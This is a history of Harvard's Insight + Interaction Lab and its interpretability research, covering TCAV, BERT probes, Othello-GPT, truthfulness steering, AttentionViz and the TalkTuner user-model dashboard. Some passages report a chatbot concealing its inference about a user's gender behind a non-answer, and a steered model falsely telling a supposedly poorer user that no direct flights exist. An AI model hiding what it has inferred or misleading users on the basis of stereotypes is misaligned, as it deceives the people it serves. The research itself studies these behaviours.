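# The Harvard Insight + Interaction Lab: its founding, members and turn to interpretability

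## From Google to Harvard, 2020 to 2022

The Insight + Interaction Lab is a research group at Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), led by computer science professors Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. It mainly studies interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, a feature for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, calls interpretability the lab's "animating idea". SEAS lists the group under human-computer interaction. Both labels fit, and the combination sets the lab apart, because most interpretability research is done by experts for other experts. Viégas, in *AI Dashboard Design*, a talk from December 2024, argued that interpretability will make neural networks safer and more effective only if lay users also have access to it. The lab's best-known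 product, TalkTuner, follows from that view. It is a prototype chatbot that shows users what the model has inferred about them.

Both founders came to AI from other fields. Viégas, who is from Brazil, trained in design and earned her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab; Wattenberg has a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley. They began working together in 2003 and later led IBM's Visual Communication Lab, which built Many Eyes, a public website for visualizing data. In 2010 they left to start a studio, Flowing Media, which Google acquired three months later, according to the MIT Media Lab. At Google they made visualizations for products such as Search and YouTube. Their 2012 wind map uses National Weather Service forecasts to animate surface winds over the United States. According to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, it was the first website that New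 York's Museum of Modern Art acquired. In the same article, Viégas describes a meteorologist who had looked at such data every day for 25 years but needed the wind map to understand some of the differences in wind patterns.

### Interpretability at Google

In July 2017, Wattenberg and Viégas (*PAIR*, 2017) announced the People + AI Research initiative (PAIR), a Google group that would study how people and AI systems interact. 9to5Google reported that it had 12 full-time staff. The founders divided its research by audience: engineers who build AI, specialists such as doctors and farmers who work with it, and everyday users. PAIR's first software, a pair of tools named Facets, showed engineers the data used to train their models, on the reasoning that machine learning requires debugging data as well as code. One of the group's two visiting academics, Brendan Meade, was a Harvard professor,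 so PAIR had a link to Harvard four years before its founders moved there.

Facets dealt only with data. Looking inside the model requires three further ideas: activations, probes and interventions. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. The network learns to compute useful values during training, and nobody assigns them a meaning. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes.

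Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, compare the instruments they want for AI with a car's gas gauge and an oven's thermometer. An oven can also illustrate activations, probes and interventions. Suppose a repairer opens an oven and finds dozens of unlabelled wires. The voltages on the wires are the activations. She heats the oven to known temperatures, records the voltages and works out a rule, the probe, that converts the voltage on one wire into degrees. The probe may be perfectly accurate even if the wire only lights a lamp on the door. To learn whether the oven uses that wire to control its heat, she has to perform an intervention, which means putting a false voltage on the wire and seeing whether the heating element switches on or off.

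PAIR's researchers were working along these lines well before the move to Harvard. The clearest example is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg, Viégas and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. At the time, researchers usually explained an image classifier with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the model's answer. But people think about images in terms of features such as stripes, and want to know whether those mattered when the model recognised a zebra.

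The method represents a concept as a direction. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the trained network, and records the activations at one layer. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough. If the layer has *m* activations, each picture becomes a point in *m*-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, $v$. Up to this point the method is a probe, which shows only that someone can read "striped" from the layer.

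The next step tests whether the model's answer depends on that direction. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations on a picture $x$, and $h$ for the score that the rest of the network computes from them for the class "zebra". The sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes in that picture is a directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

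The sign of $S(x)$ shows whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny distance in the stripes direction. Calculus lets the researcher work out the effect of this very small intervention without carrying it out. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. At a score of 0.9, a nudge towards stripes would raise the zebra score in nine zebra pictures out of ten. The TCAV score does not measure the size of the rise, so a faint effect in every picture counts as much as a strong one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that includes size.

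Any set of pictures, even one chosen at random, gives some vector, so a concept vector can be meaningless. To guard against this, the researchers trained each concept vector many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random pictures, and kept the concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a standard image classifier, "dotted" seemed important for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed.

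When Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines and that the concept "female" mattered for aprons, although gender was not among the labels the networks had learnt. Plausible results like these are weaker evidence for a method of explanation than a controlled experiment. Kim and colleagues also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on captions will fail on pictures without them, so its accuracy on such pictures gives an independent check on what it had learnt to use. The TCAV scores agreed closely with this check. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks could tell whether the picture or the caption had mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give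 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The smaller medical trial used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4, and a single doctor judged the results. For the worst grade, the model responded to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it also responded to a kind of aneurysm that points to a higher grade, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV could diagnose the problem but not fix it. TalkTuner later gave chatbot users roughly the kind of control she wanted.

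The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has a section on TCAV. Doubts about this family of methods have grown since. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learnt nothing. TCAV's test against random pictures catches a meaningless concept, but it does not compare the trained network with an untrained one. Saliency maps had failed that check in work that Kim and colleagues cite.

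Two years after TCAV, which dealt with pictures, both founders co-wrote a study of BERT, a Google language model. Of their work at Google, this study is the closest to what the lab would do at Harvard. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) examined how the model stores grammar and meaning. To study grammar, the researchers trained a linear probe on BERT's attention values, which determine how much each word draws on every other word. The probe correctly classified whether two words stood in a direct grammatical relation 85.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second probe identified the right relation out of 30 in 71.9% of cases.

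To study word meaning, they began, as usual, with a visualization. They took 1,000 sentences containing a word such as "die", extracted BERT's activations for that word in each one, and plotted them in two dimensions. Three senses of "die" fell into separate clusters, and within one cluster the points were spread out according to how many people were dying. They then built a simple classifier that assigned each word to the sense with the nearest average activation. It scored 71.1 on a standard test of distinguishing word senses, higher than any earlier result.

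Coenen and colleagues also trained a probe to find a smaller space that holds word sense, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the activations reduced from 768 numbers to 128, the trained probe scored 71.2 and a random probe of the same shape scored 69.6. Training helped a little, but most of the information survived even a random reduction. The researchers also only read the activations, and did not edit them to see whether BERT's behaviour changed. The lab's later study of a network playing the board game Othello added that step.

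PAIR also turned some of this research into software. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) presents an open-source program that lets researchers examine a language model on one example or a whole dataset, and change an input to see the effect.

### The appointments

SEAS announced the two appointments on 2 November 2020, according to Harvard SEAS's *Martin Wattenberg*. Wattenberg was to start in fall 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, both as Gordon McKay Professors of Computer Science. Both would also be affiliated with Harvard Business School, where Wattenberg is a Chandra Fellow. Viégas received a second chair, as Sally Starling Seaver Professor at the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study.

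Harvard's announcement presented the founders as visualization experts and did not use the word "interpretability". But IEEE VIS's *Capstone Speakers*, a biography for the 2021 edition of the main visualization conference, already described their machine-learning work as focusing on "transparency and interpretability". Their turn to interpretability therefore began before Harvard and happened during their Google years as much as at the lab.

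The reasons Wattenberg gave for moving come close to describing a research programme in interpretability. When a new deep learning system works well, he said, "there's still a lot of mystery about how it works", and he called that a basic scientific problem, appealing in itself and perhaps informative about the human mind. Viégas spoke more about wanting to collaborate with people in health care, government, biology and law. She saw possibilities at Harvard "that don't exist in industry" and looked forward to making art again. Both were speaking for a hiring announcement, where people seldom air grievances, so they may not have given all their reasons.

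The founders stayed at Google. They planned to give up the day-to-day management of PAIR but continue providing its strategic direction, and Wattenberg hoped for collaborations between Harvard and Google. In October 2021 the Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, incorrectly wrote that Viégas "formerly worked at Google". It was reporting on a Harvard SEAS statement, *Seven join Harvard computer science faculty*, which described her as arriving from Google, "where she co-leads" PAIR. The reporter probably took "from Google" to mean that she had quit. In November 2023, Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* still described her as a principal scientist at Google and co-leader of PAIR.

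More recent biographies still list the Google jobs but describe them more modestly. Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas*, her profile at a Harvard AI institute as of June 2026, describes her as a Principal Scientist at Google who "co-founded" PAIR, but does not mention leading it. IAPP's *Fernanda Viégas*, from a privacy professionals' association, had the same sentences in August 2025, so the two count as one piece of evidence. On his own website in January 2026, Wattenberg calls himself a "part-time member" of PAIR, which is now part of Google DeepMind. That sounds like a smaller role than strategic direction, although neither founder's biography dates any change or says how much time the job takes.

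Viégas and Wattenberg's connection to Google is easy to miss in their writing as professors. *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), which sets out their case for AI dashboards, lists Harvard as their only affiliation. The edited 2025 version cites Google's "Why This Ad" feature as a precedent, but its author note also lists only Harvard. Their positions at Google were public, but readers of either version would have had to look them up.

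### The lab's name and starting date

Neither the SEAS announcements nor the founders' biographies give a founding date for the lab, and the 2020 announcement does not mention a lab. The earliest year linked to the lab's name is 2022, when Catherine Yeh began a doctorate under both founders. Her *CV* (Yeh, 2025) lists research at the "Insight & Interaction Lab" from that year, but she updated it in January 2025 and may have applied a later name to her first years.

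Contemporary evidence of the lab starts later, in November 2023, when Viégas gave a talk at Radcliffe and showed the audience "the lab that myself and Professor Martin Wattenberg lead". The quotation comes from a machine-made transcript on Coconote, in which she does not name the lab. In May 2024 Yeh's GitHub profile used the full name in the present tense, apparently the earliest contemporary public use that can be dated. Harvard SEAS's *Research*, a list of the school's human-computer interaction groups, offers a small further hint. Its introduction mentions two groups, but the list has three, with Insight + Interaction last, so someone probably added it to an older list. The best estimate for the lab's start is 2022, when Viégas was due to join Wattenberg at Harvard and Yeh began her doctorate.

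## First studies of what models represent, 2022 to 2023

In October 2022, about a year after Wattenberg arrived at Harvard, he, Viégas and four co-authors released *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a study of a small network that had learnt to play the board game Othello. They wanted to understand how language models that learn only to predict the next word can also write code and solve logic puzzles. Such a model may memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations in its training text, or it may build a world model, an internal representation of the process that generates the text. They chose a game because its "world" is just the board, so they could check exactly whether a network represents it.

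Their acknowledgements thank the Insight + Interaction Lab by name, as do those of two more papers from May and June 2023. The name was therefore in public use before the GitHub profile of May 2024.

### A network that learnt Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because colours keep changing, a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

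The network, Othello-GPT, is a GPT-style language model with eight layers. It processed each game like a sentence of up to 60 words, with each word naming the square where a player put a disc. The researchers gave it no information about the rules or the existence of a board. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

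On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of the game tree, but its error rate was only 0.02%.

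They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for similar probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. A test on the untrained network partly addresses this doubt. Nonlinear probes still had an error rate of about 25% there, so they could not work out the board from just any activations that carry traces of the moves, and training had made the board much easier to read.

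Li and colleagues then took the step that the BERT study had left out and edited the activations. Let $x$ be the activations at the latest move, $p(x)$ the board that the probe reads from them, and $B'$ the same board with one disc flipped. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the activations by

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \alpha \, \nabla_x E\big(p(x), B'\big)$$

Here $E$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, its gradient $\nabla_x E$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The procedure reverses ordinary probe training by holding the probe fixed and changing the activations until the probe's output matches the altered board. One edit was not enough, because later layers also use earlier, unedited activations and partly restore the original disc. Edits at five successive layers worked best.

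If the network uses this board to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on $B'$. In 1,000 test positions, the researchers counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on these impossible boards are the best evidence in the study, since no game in the training data could have contained such a board.

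The researchers also used these edits to map which squares a predicted move depended on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the move's probability fell. They describe the resulting "latent saliency maps" as a generalisation of TCAV. For the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. For the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that imitates players trying to win.

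### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues wrongly concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", and Wattenberg helped correct the mistake within a year. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels. Its linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. They reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used black and white as labels.

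The labels matter because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A linear probe cannot use that rule to convert the labels to colors, but a small neural network can. The nonlinear probes of 2022 were probably doing this conversion themselves.

The right labels made editing much simpler. The researchers turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer, with no repeated adjustment. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

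Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the first study. The results are consistent with its main finding, that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but they do contradict its claim that the representation is nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues draw a lesson about "projecting our preconceptions", because black and white seem the natural labels to a person watching the game, but the network had learnt different ones. The correction came mostly from outside the lab. Nanda, then an independent researcher, made the discovery, and Lee, then at the University of Michigan, ran the experiments in the paper. Wattenberg helped with the writing and contributed an analogy. They could do this work because the first team had released its network.

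A later check supports the mine/yours labels. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. A predictor that used who had placed each disc and how long ago, but never changed a disc's colour, was right about 80% of the time. A linear black/white probe scored 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear mine/yours probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the no-flip predictor and perfect accuracy.

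The lab returned to the network in 2026 with *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026). The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, and nothing in them shows that "A1 is mine" and "A1 is yours" concern the same square. Lee and his co-authors built a probe from shared parts: a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state, and a matrix $B$, computed from the activations, which records what is where. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is $r_s^\top B f_c$. This probe was 99% accurate with just over half as many parameters as the linear ones. They suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. The smaller number of parameters supports this idea, but their editing experiments do not settle it, because edits based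 on either kind of probe brought errors close to zero.

### How much of a world model?

All these edits tested the network on predicting legal moves, the task it had learnt. In 2025 two groups went further and reached opposite conclusions.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the games from the first study. After training on all the synthetic games, every model had an illegal-move rate below 0.1%, but the rate was between about 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They then mapped one model's activations onto another's and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier studies offered.

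This evidence looks weaker because the study measured similarities between models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves in roughly 27% to 38% of synthetic positions. Models that have not yet learnt the rules may resemble each other because they all track something simpler, such as which squares are full. The study also includes no edits to activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises research that provides better support. That research found linear board representations even in single-layer networks, and clearer ones in deeper networks.

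Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT raised the challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They argue that a model with a world model should rely on it when learning something new. In their most striking example, a network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

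For Othello, they gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small set of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. Write $\phi(X)$ for the board that results from a sequence of moves $X$, and $\hat m_D(X)$ for the label that the network predicts after training on dataset $D$. Two scores summarise the results:

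$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big)$$

R-IB is high if a network treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes between different boards. Training on Othello first did not improve either score for a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT. Its R-IB was 0.703, compared with 0.708 without that training, and its D-IB was 0.624, compared with 0.843. In four other types of network, Othello training raised R-IB but again lowered D-IB.

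Vafa and colleagues think that the networks treat different boards as the same when they allow the same moves. When they trained a network to output the board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. They write that it had recovered "enough of" the board to determine those moves.

Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has shortcuts that do not need every square. Yet edits to its internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game. The average number of errors was 0.112, against 1.988 without an edit.

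The two sets of findings are compatible. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict legal moves, so it does not rely on surface statistics alone. It also seems to take shortcuts, and networks like it do not reliably use the board when they learn a new task. Othello-GPT has a world model by the 2022 study's definition, an understandable model of the process behind the training sequences, but not by the stricter definition that Vafa and his co-authors propose. These findings do not settle what happens in models of natural language, which the 2022 study left to future work.

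### Steering a language model towards the truth

The lab next intervened on real language models. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Meta's LLaMA-7B was about 40 percentage points less accurate on these questions than a probe trained to tell true answers from false ones from the model's activations. The researchers took this as a sign that the model contains information about what is true that its answers don't reflect. The gap somewhat exaggerates this, because a probe would be right about half the time by guessing, while a model that writes its own answers would be right by chance far less often.

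Their method acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. They recorded each head's output at the end of thousands of question-and-answer pairs and trained a linear probe on it to classify the answers as true or false. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then intervened only on the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

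While the model writes an answer, the method pushes each chosen head in a "truthful" direction. If $z_h$ is the output that head $h$ would normally produce, the method changes it to

$$\tilde z_h = z_h + \alpha \, \sigma_h \, \theta_h$$

and the rest of the layer then works as usual. The direction $\theta_h$ points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, $\sigma_h$ is the typical spread of outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which the researchers set to 15 after trying a range of values. The model gets the same push at every word it writes.

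The choice of direction made a large difference. In one comparison, the model scored 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's own direction and 42.3% with the difference between averages. The probe's direction did little better than a random one, so a direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it.

In the main result, the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract describes this score as truthfulness, but it is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by answering "I have no comment" to everything.

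That precaution was necessary, because stronger pushes did produce more such answers. Vicuna, another LLaMA variant, went from 55.6% to 88.6% true answers, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's prediction error rose by more than a quarter, though Li and colleagues call the increase in error "relatively low". On three other sets of questions, the directions learnt from TruthfulQA raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

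These scores come from small 2023 models and are now of historical interest, but the comparison between prompting and intervention remains more relevant. LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with a few example questions and answers in its prompt, 43.5% with intervention alone, and 51.4% with both.

Later studies mostly agree that prompting is hard to beat. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting with steering through activations on personality, sentiment and language. Prompting was better overall, and steering matched or beat it only for the broadest kind of instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest this is because a prompt strongly affects the activations at some words and barely affects those at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. Their method varies the strength of steering from word to word, and it compares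 favourably with prompting on *AxBench* (2025), a standard test of steering.

Results on that benchmark also depend on how carefully researchers choose what to steer. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, did poorly at first. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought them close to the performance of a light form of retraining by selecting and labelling the features better. A prompt is still usually the better first choice for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour. Steering was useful to the lab because it acts directly on a representation that a probe has found, as TalkTuner's controls later did.

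### Pictures of attention

*AttentionViz*, released in May 2023, drew on the founders' older skill in visualization. Researchers usually studied attention by drawing lines between the words of one sentence at a time. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to see how an attention head behaves across many sentences, and to compare all the heads of a model at once.

Each attention head turns every word into two vectors, a query and a key. How much word $i$ draws on word $j$ depends on the dot product of $i$'s query $q_i$ and $j$'s key $k_j$:

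$$\mathrm{attn}(i,j) = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\langle q_i, k_m\rangle/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The idea was to plot the queries and keys together, so that a query would lie close to the keys it attends to. In the raw data this often fails, because the keys sit in a separate cloud or differ greatly in size from the queries.

Two adjustments fix much of the problem without changing the attention. Adding the same vector $v$ to every key adds $\langle q_i, v\rangle$ to each of word $i$'s dot products, which cancels out in the fraction. The researchers could therefore shift the keys to overlap the queries. They could also multiply all queries by a number $c$ and divide all keys by it, since the dot products stay the same. They chose the $c$ that made distance follow attention most closely. On a sample of Wikipedia sentences, the average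 correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match. Standard methods then reduce the vectors, which have 64 dimensions in these models, to two or three dimensions.

The tool shows all 144 heads of a model in one grid. The points for several heads in BERT's third layer form spirals. Colouring the points by their position in the sentence showed that the spirals arise because words in these heads attend mainly to their neighbours. In a model that processes images, one head arranged patches by brightness and another by hue.

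The researchers found unexpected patterns in some of the pictures. In GPT-2, queries and keys often differed greatly in size, and none of the experts they interviewed could explain why. After the team noticed this, another group published a paper identifying out-of-control query and key sizes as a cause of unstable training. In the image model, one head's plot consisted of tight, isolated pairs because each patch attended only to itself. The researchers compared the head's query and key matrices and found a correlation of 0.94, so the head had learnt nearly the same transformation twice.

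That last case is the best argument for visualization in interpretability, because the picture suggested something specific that the researchers could check in the model's weights. They did not check most of the other patterns this way. Flattening 64 dimensions into two distorts distances, and one of the experts asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Yeh and colleagues accepted the point and proposed tying what users see to interventions. AttentionViz let users explore a model's attention but not change it.

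## A chatbot that shows its picture of the user, 2023 to 2025

TalkTuner, which the lab released in June 2024, let people change the model. The idea grew out of a 2023 conversation in which Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a work dinner. In Weaver's account, ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. According to The Harvard Crimson, it did not acknowledge the switch. English speakers would probably miss this behaviour, because English does not force a speaker to choose a gender for the other person, as Portuguese usually does.

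Viégas and Wattenberg wondered whether ChatGPT contained a model of the user's gender, but they could not tell from the exchange alone. In their May 2023 essay, *The System Model and the User Model*, they concede that the statistics of the training text could produce the same switch in any language model that takes in enough of the conversation. They call their argument "tentative and untested" and say they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

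They proposed that if chatbots contain interpretable models of the world, the interface should display the important parts next to the conversation. They expected the user model and a "system model" to matter almost everywhere. The system model covers the chatbot's own behaviour, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction. They wanted plain gauges rather than cartoon faces, because faces would imply too much. They also thought a display would be useful when the internal model was wrong or unstable. For example, the cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes while the real ones wait at a light, which reminds the driver that the system is fallible.

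The essay was more tentative about what to show users. A chatbot's estimate of a user's gender may matter for clothing advice, but automated guesses about gender cause problems, and a programmer may not like seeing a low estimate of their skill.

Viégas visited Britain's National Railway Museum in the summer of 2023. The Crimson reported that the visit inspired the dashboard, but the essay had already appeared by then, so the visit can only have supplied a historical parallel. She told Harvard Magazine that early steam locomotives had controls for moving and stopping but no gauges for things like water consumption, and that some exploded. Engineers later built whole railway cars to measure how locomotives performed.

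### Reading the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the proposal into a working prototype. The twelve authors, all at Harvard, combined interpretability, interface design and user research. They used Meta's chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B because its weights were openly available, which let them access its activations.

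The researchers needed conversations labelled with facts about the user to train probes. They could not find a suitable collection, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate both sides of 13,900 conversations. In a typical prompt, they specified the imaginary user's gender and asked for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender". They then used GPT-4 to infer the user's attributes from the text. Its answers matched the assigned label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably classify education.

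The reading probes work as follows. After the user's latest message, the system appends an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and records the activations at its last word. For each group, a linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\langle x, \theta \rangle)$$

where $x$ is the list of 5,120 activations at one layer, $\theta$ is the probe's list of weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The dashboard shows this number as a percentage. A reading of 90% male means that the activations strongly resemble those from conversations that a language model wrote for male users.

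Asking the chatbot directly works much worse. When the researchers asked LLaMa2Chat for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations, and its accuracy was 10%, against 94% for the reading probe. Forcing its reply to begin with a phrase like the probe's unfinished sentence raised its accuracy to 86%. In one example, the chatbot's middle layers pointed to the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a non-answer, so a user who relied on the reply would have concluded that the chatbot had made no inference.

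### Changing the user model

The lab's work on truthfulness had already shown that the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained separate control probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the chatbot is about to answer a real request. To change the user model, they shift the activations:

$$\hat{x} + N\hat{v}$$

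Here $\hat{x}$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{v}$ is the control probe's direction for the chosen group, and $N$ is the strength. They set $N$ to 8 and applied the shift in layers 20 to 29 until the answer was complete.

In one of their test questions, an imaginary user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. Without intervention, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. The researchers then added the "low socioeconomic status" direction, multiplied by eight, to the activations without changing the conversation, and the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights. Recommending a cheaper flight would have been ordinary tailoring, but this answer was false, and a user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that an estimate of their income had influenced it. The example does not show that a poorer user would get the same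 answer in normal use, since the researchers chose both the direction and how strongly to apply it.

For a broader test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute and produced two answers to each, intended for contrasting users such as an adolescent and an older adult. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the users, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Attribute | Groups | Accuracy of reading probe | Successful changes with reading probe | Successful changes with control probe |
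|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | Male, female | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The control probes succeeded more often than the reading probes on every attribute, although they were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. Over all 120 questions, the control probes succeeded about 117 times and the reading probes about 105 times. The chatbot's answers often changed in tone as well as content. For a user with little schooling, it described DNA as "a special book". For an upper-class user who asked about cars, it opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" and listed Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. When pushed more strongly towards high status, it suggested more expensive cars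 and apartments.

These scores depend heavily on what language models associate with different kinds of people. Language models wrote the training conversations, and GPT-4 checked them and judged the results. A successful change to "female" therefore means the answer moved towards what GPT-4 associates with women. Some questions, such as one about shaving facial hair, also made the difference easy to spot.

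The researchers at first included non-binary users, but removed the category after finding that the generated data and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. They also treated the four attributes as independent, so they did not establish whether changing one affects the others.

### Nineteen people try the dashboard

TalkTuner puts the dashboard to the left of an ordinary chat window. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and the readings change as the conversation goes on. Users can click an arrow to pin an attribute and then have the chatbot answer again.

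Chen and colleagues watched 19 people use the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. The participants tried a plain version, one with the dashboard but no controls, and the full system. Sixteen were students or researchers, most had a background in science or technology, and all had used chatbots before.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the user model existed and was so accurate. But a dashboard that always showed "adult, college, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time across the whole group, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women.

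Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. When one woman asked for camping ideas, the dashboard classified her as a man with little schooling. It classified another woman the same way after she wrote that she owned no dresses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could be due to chance because there were so few participants, but the individual errors look like stereotypes.

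A dashboard can accurately show the chatbot's picture of the user even when that picture is wrong. One man saw himself listed as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the false reading explained the suggestions. Accuracy about the chatbot matters more for the lab's purpose than accuracy about the user, but the study has only anecdotal evidence of it, because the researchers compared the readings with the participants' real attributes and not with the chatbot's behaviour.

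Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its user model was accurate. Others lost trust when they used the controls and discovered stereotypes. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman who got better answers that way said, "It made me sad". Another participant had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he used the controls to lower his socioeconomic status. The researchers had not expected that kind of bias.

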